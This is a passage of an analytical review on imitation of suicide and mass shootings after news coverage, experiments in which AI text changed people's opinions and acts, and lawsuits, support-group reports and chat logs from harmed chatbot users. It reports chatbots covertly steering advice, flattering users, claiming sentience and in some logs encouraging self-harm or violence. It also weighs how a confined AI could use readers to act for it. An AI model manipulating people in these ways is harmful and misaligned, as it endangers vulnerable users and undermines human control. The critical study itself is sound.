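The most obvious weakness is that national statistics do not show who read what, so people who died in the weeks after a celebrity may never have seen the news. Fu and Chan cite one study in which, after a South Korean celebrity's death, researchers interviewed people who had survived a suicide attempt. Of those interviewed, 89% had seen the coverage, which proves little by itself because most of the country had probably seen it too. A quarter said that the news had influenced them, but people can be wrong about their own reasons, especially after a crisis. The pattern in the deaths is stronger evidence.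 It is difficult to think of an unrelated cause that would begin within days of the news, affect mostly people of similar age and gender to the celebrity, favour the method in the reports, and do nothing after celebrities died of illness.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Researchers tend to study a celebrity's death because they suspect it had an effect. Fu and Chan tried to avoid this by searching the archives of major South Korean newspapers and broadcasters for every entertainer who had died by suicide between 2003 and 2009. They found 13 and counted three who died in the same week as one incident, for a total of 11. Deaths rose significantly after only three of these incidents.

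The other eight may still have had an effect. About 235 people died by suicide in South Korea in an average week, and the margin of error for each incident was roughly 40 deaths either way, so an effect of 13%, or about 30 deaths, would be too small to detect in a single incident. A simple average over all 11 incidents gives 25 extra deaths in the week, or about 11%, close to the result of the meta-analysis. However, much of that comes from the week in which three celebrities died, which had an estimated 149 extra deaths. Without that week the average is about 5%.

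Other evidence suggests that case selection inflates the usual figure. In the BMJ meta-analysis, studies of a single celebrity gave a rate ratio of 1.17, while studies of several gave 1.08. The single celebrities were often entertainers, however, so fame may explain part of the gap. Domaradzki cites a Japanese study of 109 prominent people that found an immediate rise of 4.7%. A typical celebrity suicide probably raises deaths by suicide by about 5 to 8%, with larger rises after the deaths of the most famous.

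Another objection is that the news may only bring forward deaths that would have happened soon anyway. Fu and Chan call this displacement and suggest it as one reason some incidents shortly after a large rise had no visible effect. If each rise consisted entirely of deaths brought forward by a few weeks, an equal fall would follow. Ha and Yang found that deaths averaged 14% above the expected level over the 40 days after the news, and their tests with false dates showed no significant fall later. This kind of test would miss a fall spread thinly over several years. But bringing a death forward is still a serious harm, because many people in a crisis recover if they get through it.

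Reviews that count how many studies found an effect are not very informative, because a study too small to detect a 10% rise in suicides counts as evidence against one. Stack found a Werther effect in only 36% of 55 studies, which makes the effect seem unreliable. Domaradzki's more recent count gives it more support, with 69 studies showing harm, 16 no effect, 4 protection and 9 mixed results. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues criticised Stack's review for counting studies this way and for lacking clear criteria for which ones to include. They pooled the estimates instead, which makes better use of small studies but doesn't correct for studies that were never published.

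### Extending the idea to mass shootings

It is much harder to tell whether people also imitate violence against others, mainly because such violence is rarer. The United States had 4,003 deaths by suicide in August 2014 alone. From 2006 to 2013, it had 232 mass killings (incidents in which at least four people died besides the killer).

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, looked for imitation in the timing of these events. They used a self-exciting model, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake does with its aftershocks. The number of events that the model expects on a given day is

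baseline + n × (w₁ + w₂ + …),

with one *w* for each earlier event. Here *n* is the average number of new events that one event directly leads to, and *w* is the share of its influence that falls on the day in question. For an event that happened *k* days ago,

w = e^(−(k−1)/T) − e^(−k/T),

which is largest on the first day and then shrinks. *T* is the average delay in days. The baseline covers everything except imitation, and Towers and colleagues let it drift over time and vary with the day of the week or the season where the data called for it. They then checked whether the model fitted the dates significantly better than one with *n* set to zero.

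The 176 mass killings with firearms showed evidence of contagion. The best estimate of *n* was 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.56, and *T*, the average delay, was about 13 days. At those values, a mass killing adds 0.022 to the number expected the next day and about 0.008 two weeks later, compared with an average of 0.08 a day. Because 13 days is only the average delay, some of the influence comes later (more than a third of it), although people often summarise the result by saying that contagion lasts 13 days. The interval for *T* is very wide, from 4 to 47 days. For 188 school shootings, *n* was 0.22 and the average delay was again 13 days.

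Towers and colleagues inferred the role of news coverage, which they did not measure, partly from geography. Events close together in time were no closer together on the map, as one would expect if the influence travelled through national media. They also found no significant contagion in shootings with three or fewer deaths, and suggested that these are too common to attract much attention. This second argument is weak because the estimate of *n* for the smaller shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, but with an interval from 0.00 to 0.62. The data therefore do not show that the less publicised shootings are less contagious.

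### Disputes over the shooting data

In 2017 Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek analysed the same 232 mass killings and found no more clustering than chance would produce. They compared the proportion of killings that happened within 14 days of the previous one with the proportion expected if the killings were spread randomly over time.

Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that this test could not have settled the question, because 69% of killings would fall within 14 days of the previous one if timing were random, and 71% would under their contagion model. The two models differ mostly in the first few days, when the contagion model predicts a cluster of events, so a two-week window hides the difference. When they tested both models on 102 new mass killings from 2014 to October 2017, the contagion model again fitted the gaps between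 events better.

This is a good answer to Lankford and Tomek, and testing a model on new data is a better check than most studies in this literature provide. But it shows only that mass killings cluster. James Alan Fox, a criminologist at Northeastern University, told The Trace (2023) that events can cluster because of outside forces such as economic conditions, and that school shootings happen only when school is in session. The flexible baseline accounts for school terms and slow economic changes, but it would miss an unknown cause that came and went within a few weeks.

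The size of the effect also depends on which shootings researchers count. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, used a self-exciting model that makes no assumption about how quickly the influence fades. They fitted it to four American datasets:

| Dataset | Events | Later events that each one leads to | Share of those within two weeks |
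|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Stanford University | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| *Mother Jones* magazine | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

The estimates in the last column run from 2% to 90%, a wider range than we would expect if contagion were a stable feature of mass shootings. Some of the higher estimates are probably too high, because Boyd and Molyneux assumed a constant baseline although shootings became more common over the period (40% of those in the *Mother Jones* data fell in the last five of 21 years). This assumption tends to make a long-term rise look like contagion. In three of the four datasets, the shootings with the most victims led to the fewest later ones, although they presumably got the most coverage. These estimates are very uncertain, but they do not support the idea that publicity drives the clustering.

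Studies that directly measured coverage disagree about whether it leads to more shootings. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* links the amount of online coverage of a shooting to later shootings in the United States. The analysis considered only the most recent shooting each time and could not account for the growth of social media. Fox and colleagues later modelled shootings and news coverage together. News coverage rose after a shooting, as one would expect, but they could detect hardly any change in the number of shootings soon after coverage rose.

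### Motive and form

*When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) presents a hypothesis about one rare kind of violence, killings of children by mothers with psychosis. Mohiyeddini did not conduct a systematic review, and the paper is useful here mainly for its assessment of the evidence on imitation. Mohiyeddini considers suicide the best-established case and the population evidence on mass killings mixed. Mohiyeddini attributes the disagreement between Towers and Lankford partly to different definitions, which seems to be a mistake, since they used the same data. But Mohiyeddini is right that whether the national rate rises after a shooting is a different question from whether a particular offender copied an earlier one. Some offenders clearly model themselves on earlier attackers, and this could be true without any visible change in the rate.

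Mohiyeddini also separates the motive for an act from its form, meaning its method, setting and timing. The criminologist Ray Surette found that a minority of prisoners had tried to copy a crime they had seen in the media, and that they usually copied the technique. Most already had a motive. If severe violence works the same way, a news report mainly changes how somebody attacks, and less often whether they do. Counting attacks would then miss most of the report's influence, including any change that made attacks deadlier.

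Judging individual cases of imitation by resemblance can lead to serious errors, as a 2002 murder trial in Texas shows. The defendant was a mother with a long history of psychotic illness who had killed her children. An expert witness testified that a television drama had recently shown a similar case in which the mother was acquitted, and the prosecution suggested that she had copied it. The jury convicted her. No such episode existed, and an appeals court reversed the conviction. In 2006 a second jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity.

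Even when the earlier story is real, a person already thinking about violence may seek out stories that match those thoughts, so the resemblance would exist even if the story had no influence. Mohiyeddini therefore proposes a stricter test, in which investigators look for dated evidence, such as searches, messages or plans, that the person's thinking changed after they saw the story. The change must be specific to the story and not explained by the person's earlier state, and news readers rarely leave a record that could show this.

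## Measuring persuasion: experiments in which AI text changed what people did

It is hard to know what newspaper readers would have done without a story. Experimenters can get closer to an answer for AI text by choosing at random who talks to an AI system, because any difference between the groups too large to be chance must then come from the conversation. Most of the AI systems in these experiments also had instructions to influence the reader, whereas editors who report a death don't want readers to imitate it.

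Most of the experiments measured opinions, usually as agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some measured stated intentions, such as willingness to share a message. Only a few recorded acts, such as giving away money, although acts are what matter for a confined system.

### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison with human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The partner was either a leading AI model or a human, and nobody told participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

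The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, 4.6 points less than AI did. Nineteen professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than AI.

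AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of text it produces. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received eight hours of coaching. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

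The fourth experiment measured donations. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence, so AI was slightly more than three times as effective. But the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If AI's lead of 14.7 pence is right, the true multiple could be anywhere from about two to eleven.

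Much of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 points higher with AI, and that difference is more relevant than the overall lead to whether text can turn a reader into an actuator.

### The gap between opinion and act

Far more studies measure opinions than actions, so it would be useful to know whether changes in opinion predict changes in action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails. Conversations with AI, averaging seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points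 in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies it was 0.18. With so few data points, a fairly strong correlation could easily have gone undetected. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies).

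The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition, although opinions changed mostly among those who had not. AI seems to have added signatures more by prompting supporters to act than by persuading opponents to sign.

The gap also depends on the subject. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model argued for one side of a policy, one of two investment funds, or one of two food supplements, while a comparison group read cards that favoured one side. In the investment task, people who talked to the model were more likely to stake their own bonus money. In the policy task, they were more likely to say they would sign a petition, but not significantly more likely to donate. In the health task, the model changed more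 people's preferences than the cards did when it was explicitly told to manipulate them, but it had no significant effect on whether they gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Because the cards were also one-sided, this shows only that the model was not significantly better than the cards at getting people to act.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 3,996 Americans who discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI that argued for the theory substantially raised belief in it but hardly changed the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards. The posts changed considerably when the AI argued against the theory. Perhaps people are reluctant to repeat a dubious claim in public even when they find it plausible.

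### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, participants had agreed to a conversation about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

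Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The conversation's effect was about 11 times as large in standard deviations and about 20 times as large in percentage points, so the exact ratio means little.

The contrast suggests that a chatbot cannot easily change political views by slipping arguments into conversations about other things. The groups probably also differed in how much argument they received, so the contrast doesn't show that secrecy weakens an argument. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may hardly ever mention economic policy, whereas an open conversation is entirely about it. The open conversation also came at the end of the trial, so its effect had less time to fade.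 The trial measured opinions on one policy, so it doesn't show whether covert influence changes what people do.

Covert steering looks much more effective when people ask for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about choices such as which weight-loss medication to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Some of the AI advisers were secretly instructed to promote a worse option. They raised the odds that people would prefer it five- to eightfold, a shift of up to 38 points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. More than three quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful. The experiment measured stated preferences, so some people might have reconsidered before spending money. But it suggests that hidden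 aims are most dangerous when they influence advice that readers have asked for, because the readers have already raised the subject.

### Duration, personal data and labels

Most of the change in opinion faded within months. In an earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost nothing would have been left by then, so a small part of the change may last. The researchers also gave participants in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and found no detectable effect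 on how much they donated.

The fading of persuasive effects protects less against acts than against opinions, because some acts can't be undone. Save the Children kept the original donations, and a reader could do something irreversible an hour after a conversation, before the effect fades.

Personal data seems to make AI text more persuasive, but by less than people feared. According to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that customised messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. But Akbulut and colleagues cite an older study in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile worked better. None of these studies involved anything like a chatbot that remembers months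 of someone's confidences, or the long conversations in which some users' delusions have grown.

Labelling text as AI-written doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policy moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Although 94.6% of the participants who saw an authorship label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on their opinions or on their intentions to share the message. Some earlier studies, covered in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), found that people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, but people can rate a text poorly and still be influenced by it.

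Warning people about a chatbot's purpose works better than telling them only that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on their opinions by 6.8 points, while telling them only that it was an AI made no difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, which cut its effect by 28%. To give such a warning, somebody has to know the system's purpose, which is easy when a campaign has written the instructions but much harder when the system may have an aim its developers didn't intend.

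### From giving money to doing harm

Donating part of a pound is very different from harming oneself or someone else. The participants gave a well-known charity money they had only just received. Serious harm has far worse consequences for the reader, and most people have strong reasons not to cause it.

Persuasion may weaken even when the action requires only tedious extra effort. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues let participants raise money for the cause by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. The AI conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded. They warn that their results may not extend to higher-stakes behaviour such as vaccination.

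If AI mainly gets people to do what they already favour, it should have little effect on the great majority, who have no wish to hurt themselves or anyone else. The few who are already considering harm may be easier to persuade. But people who support a petition and haven't yet signed it usually have no reason to refuse, whereas people with suicidal thoughts often also have reasons for living, which a conversation can strengthen.

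Experiments cannot directly test whether AI text can persuade people to take actions that cause real harm because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers cannot defensibly cause such harm. The supplements and non-profits in their study were fictitious. An ethical backlash stopped a field experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts argued with users of a Reddit forum, even though the accounts were only trying to change people's views. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the comments from that experiment. In the AI-box role-plays, the decision to release an AI sounds much graver, but the AI is pretend and releasing it harms nobody.

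Testing whether a chatbot gets more people to seek help would be ethical, like the trials of recovery stories, but it would not show how well the same chatbot could discourage people from seeking help. The social media posts in the conspiracy experiments show how much persuasive effects can differ between opposite goals.

### Whether the results carry over

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes the strongest case that these effects don't carry over outside experiments. Volunteers in experiments agree to pay attention to long, fact-filled messages that people elsewhere can ignore. In the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them, and just 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet Democrats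 outperformed their polls by about four points in key races. None of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject drew much engagement from real audiences.

The election result is weak evidence, since many things influence voters and an advertisement works differently from a conversation. The reply rate is stronger evidence, and the eight-week trial supports the same conclusion. Simon also argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it, and cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign, but persuasion at that cost is still far from irresistible.

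However, people open a chatbot themselves, often because they want advice, so a confined system that they consult already has the attention that campaigns struggle to get with unsolicited texts.

A low response rate also protects people less when a system has many readers. If the campaign had texted a million voters, then at the rates it reported, 17,000 would have replied and 1,700 to 3,400 would have stayed for an hour or more. If the conversations raised petition signing among those who stayed by as much as in the experiments, there would be roughly 220 to 670 extra signatures. An effect that small would rarely change the result of an election, but a plan that needs only one accomplice would get hundreds if people agreed to help as readily as they sign petitions.

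Most readers would almost certainly refuse a dangerous request from an AI, and if nobody would comply, a larger audience would add no risk. But an experiment of ordinary size cannot distinguish a compliance rate of zero from a very low one. If all *n* participants refuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A trial in which 3,000 people all refused would be compatible with one reader in a thousand agreeing, or 1,000 among a million readers. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require about three million participants, all of whom refused.

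## Reading the record of chatbot users who came to harm

The public's use of chatbots is the closest thing to a large trial of text-only AI. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Some chatbots can now also browse the web or send email, but most of the recorded harm came through what people read on a screen. Unlike in a designed trial, nobody chose at random who would use a chatbot, hardly anyone measured users' health beforehand, and lawyers, journalists and researchers mostly hear about the users who came to harm.

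Some of this harm involves suicide. Anyone who is struggling can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

### Three explanations for the same record

Imagine a man who loses his job, stops sleeping, and spends his nights telling a chatbot that the neighbours are watching him. A month later he is in hospital. His chat history fits at least three explanations:

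- **Causation.** The chatbot agreed with him and added details, and without that he would have dropped the idea.
- **Selection.** He was already becoming ill, and people who are awake and frightened at three in the morning look for someone to talk to.
- **Failure to interrupt.** The chatbot didn't make him ill, but he told it about every symptom and it never suggested a doctor, as a friend probably would have.

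These explanations have different consequences for confinement. The reader was an actuator for the chatbot's text only if the text caused the act. If selection explains the harm, taking the chatbot away would not have prevented it and might have removed some comfort. If the chatbot failed to interrupt the harm, it did the reader no more harm than a diary would have, but a better chatbot could have helped. More than one explanation can be true of the same person.

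A selection effect is plausible because many people are already unwell when they use chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 24% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for mental health. With that many users in distress, some would come to harm soon after a conversation even if chatbots had no effect.

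### Lawsuits

*8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns*, an October 15, 2026 post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, puts the number of injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI at around 80. The blogger calls this count unofficial, and it includes injury claims of every kind, not only those over self-harm or delusions. The post also lists Pennsylvania among the states suing OpenAI, although the linked complaint is against Character.AI. The December total is probably somewhat higher, since Texas sued later in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

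The best-known private cases are in San Francisco. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits so that one court could handle the questions they share (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

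Not every case in these numbers involves a death. MLex calls the original 12 "wrongful death lawsuits", but the court's order, *Order Re* (2026), includes the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who is alive and alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight suits are not eight independent investigations. The states allege that ChatGPT promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide, and that it encouraged delusions, but their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A court could find that those claims misled the public without deciding whether ChatGPT's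 text caused anyone's death.

OpenAI called the seven cases of November 2025 "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing them, according to The Express Tribune. Its spokesman later used the same phrase about the epilepsy case. In reply to an earlier suit by one family, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In the San Francisco cases, the company argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families reply that features designed to create emotional intimacy are product defects. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

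Complaints are the weakest evidence in the record because one side's lawyers choose what goes into them. For example, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, attributes one death to ChatGPT alone in its statement on three suits filed in October. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and nobody outside the case can check the claim against the full transcript. For now, the complaints show only that some families and former users believe a chatbot caused harm, and how they think it did so.

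A trial could produce much better evidence, because both sides would see the transcripts and medical records, and experts would have to defend their views under questioning. But a verdict for a family would mean that the chatbot more likely than not caused harm to one person. It would not show how often the same thing happens to other users. A ruling that ChatGPT is a service would settle a legal question without establishing whether ChatGPT caused the harm.

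### Reports collected by a support group

Morrin and colleagues analysed accounts that people sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe AI chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. The group collected the accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates, blanks and accounts with too little detail, the researchers had 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Raters with clinical experience worked in pairs to record what each account mentioned, and a third rater settled disagreements.

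Of the 185 accounts, 102 (55%) described delusions, and 50 of those also described the chatbot validating the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Of all the accounts, 57% mentioned isolation, 33% a relationship breakdown, 21% a hospital admission and 17% a job loss. Four of the accounts from people other than the user described a death by suicide.

These percentages describe the accounts. We can't use them to estimate how common such harm is among users without knowing what share of the people harmed by chatbots sent in a report. The 185 reports would mean 1,850 people harmed if one in ten reported it, but 1.85 million if one in 10,000 did. Some reports may also describe harm that the chatbot had nothing to do with. We also can't tell from the accounts which chatbot is most dangerous. ChatGPT appears in 68% of them, but it may simply have the most users.

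The form also affected what people reported. The version for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had become isolated, and 84% of their accounts describe isolation, compared with 31% of users' accounts. The form may not explain the whole gap, since people in the middle of a delusion often don't notice how far they have withdrawn.

Previous illness is the finding most relevant to selection. The paper reports a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 32% of cases, but this figure is misleading because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about one. Among users who wrote about themselves, the figure was 55% (52 of 95). This is equally compatible with people who were already ill turning to chatbots and with chatbots causing harm mainly to vulnerable people. The raters also suspected a first episode of mental illness in 45% of cases, but they often disagreed about this,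 and illnesses usually begin before anybody diagnoses them.

The timing suggests that changes to ChatGPT may have contributed to the harm. Of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats. If harm rose and fell with such changes while the users stayed much the same, that would be good evidence that the changes caused it. But the number of users was also growing, and because the form went online in August 2025, people were most likely to report harm that had started recently.

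Morrin and colleagues describe their work as preliminary signal detection, a term from drug safety. Doctors' reports of suspected side effects can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for, but researchers need other data to find out whether the drug causes it and how often. The 185 accounts work well for identifying a recurring pattern, but they don't show that the chatbot caused it. In this pattern, someone comes to hold a grand or mystical belief that the chatbot appears to share, and later loses relationships or work.

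### Press reports

Reviews of press reports gather cases in a similar way, except that journalists collect them. One advantage is that a good reporter checks the story, and can interview the family, read court files and confirm that events happened when the user says they did. Journalists referred some participants in Moore and colleagues' study after investigating their cases, and the reporting supported the events described in the chats.

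Editors choose stories because they are unusual, so a review of press reports will contain too many deaths, crimes and strange beliefs, and too few people who merely slept badly for a month or lost touch with a friend. It will contain almost nobody whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor. When several outlets cover one case, a careless reviewer may count it more than once. A review can also treat an allegation as an established case. KQED's summary attributes to the lawsuits the claim that ChatGPT "drove people to self-harm", but a review that counts the article as a case drops that attribution.

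The records also share people and organisations. Moore and colleagues obtained some of their chat logs through the Human Line Project, whose chief executive is a co-author of the study of 185 accounts. They also thank Allan Brooks for putting them in touch with participants, and one of their public appeals for volunteers appeared in a Bloomberg feature about delusions. The same person could therefore appear in a lawsuit, a newspaper, the 185 accounts and the chat logs. Agreement between these sources is weaker confirmation than it would be if their cases were independent.

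Clinical records avoid some of these problems because doctors write them for treatment, whether or not anyone complains. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. But the notes include only what patients mentioned and doctors thought worth writing down.

### Chat logs

Chat logs are much better evidence than memory or reporting, because they preserve what the chatbot wrote. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 users who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. One of the users died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. When the researchers could identify the model used in a conversation, it was usually GPT-4o.

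All 19 users showed signs of delusions because the researchers left out logs that showed none. The researchers also had no logs from users who came to no harm. A chatbot that affirmed most of what these 19 people wrote may do the same for people with ordinary requests, such as help planning a kitchen extension.

The team described the messages using 28 codes, each defining one thing that a user or chatbot might do. The codes fall into five groups: sycophancy, the relationship between user and chatbot, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Checking nearly 400,000 messages by hand for every code was impractical, so the team had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, score from 0 to 10 how well each message matched each code. They also gave the model the three preceding messages as context. A code counted as present at a score of 7 or more, or 9 or more for codes about harm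 and a few others.

Researchers then labelled 560 messages themselves, without seeing the model's answers. The model agreed with the human majority on 78% of them. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that people confirmed, varied enormously from code to code:

| What the chatbot did | How often | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user's views | 65% of its messages | 15 of 18 |
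| Gave the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% of its messages | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of its messages | 13 of 14 |
| Discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help | after 56.4% of messages expressing suicidal thoughts | 7 of 10 |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | after 9.9% of messages expressing suicidal thoughts | 3 of 10 |
| Discouraged violence | after 16.7% of messages expressing violent thoughts | 3 of 10 |
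| Encouraged or facilitated violence | after 33.3% of messages expressing violent thoughts | 3 of 10 |

The percentages in the first three rows are averages across users, so the one person who contributed 31% of all the messages does not dominate them. The figures for affirmation and claims of sentience look reliable, but the figure for grand significance does not, because people rejected most of the messages the model had flagged for it.

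The rows about harm need even more care. Two researchers checked every user message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones, but they did not check all of the chatbot's replies in the same way. The 9.9% figure for encouraging self-harm corresponds to about seven of the 69 suicidal messages. If only three in ten of those flags were right, as in the test sample, the chatbot encouraged self-harm after about two. The true number may be higher, because false alarms are probably rarer straight after someone has mentioned suicide. False alarms could also make the 56.4% figure for discouraging self-harm, about 40 of the 69, too high.

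Only three of the 19 users sent five or more messages expressing suicidal thoughts, and only two sent that many expressing violent ones. The percentages therefore mostly describe how a chatbot responded to a few users in repeated crises, and they could be very different for another group of users.

The paper gives two rates for how often the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence, 17% of cases in one passage and 33.3% in the figure and its caption. The 17% is probably the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence (16.7%), copied into the wrong sentence. The logs contain at least one clear example of the chatbot encouraging or facilitating violence. When a user talked of killing people at an AI company, the chatbot suggested that he first try to bring back the AI companion he believed the company had killed, and it treated retribution afterwards as acceptable.

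Moore and colleagues also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The user expressed interest first in these exchanges, although the chatbot may have encouraged the user earlier. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages at the same stage. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to turn it romantic.

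Chat logs support the claim that the chatbot failed to interrupt better than they support either of the others. In about 29 of the 69 cases, the model detected nothing in the next three messages that discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help. A reader can see this omission in the log without knowing what would have happened otherwise. The omission is not always a fault, since acknowledging someone's feelings can be a good first response, and the chatbot did so after 66% of these messages. Several users repeatedly returned in crisis, which led Moore and colleagues to suggest that giving out helpline numbers may not be enough for everyone.

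Chat logs can rule out some causal explanations. If a user described a delusion in full before the chatbot mentioned it, the chatbot did not invent it. Causation is more likely if the chatbot introduced the idea and the user took it up, particularly when the user had doubts. In one of the 19 logs, the user brought articles and other people's accounts as evidence against the chatbot's claims, and the chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger. But the logs don't record what the user's friends said or how the user was sleeping, and Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or medical outcomes to compare with the text.

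### A survey and an emulated trial

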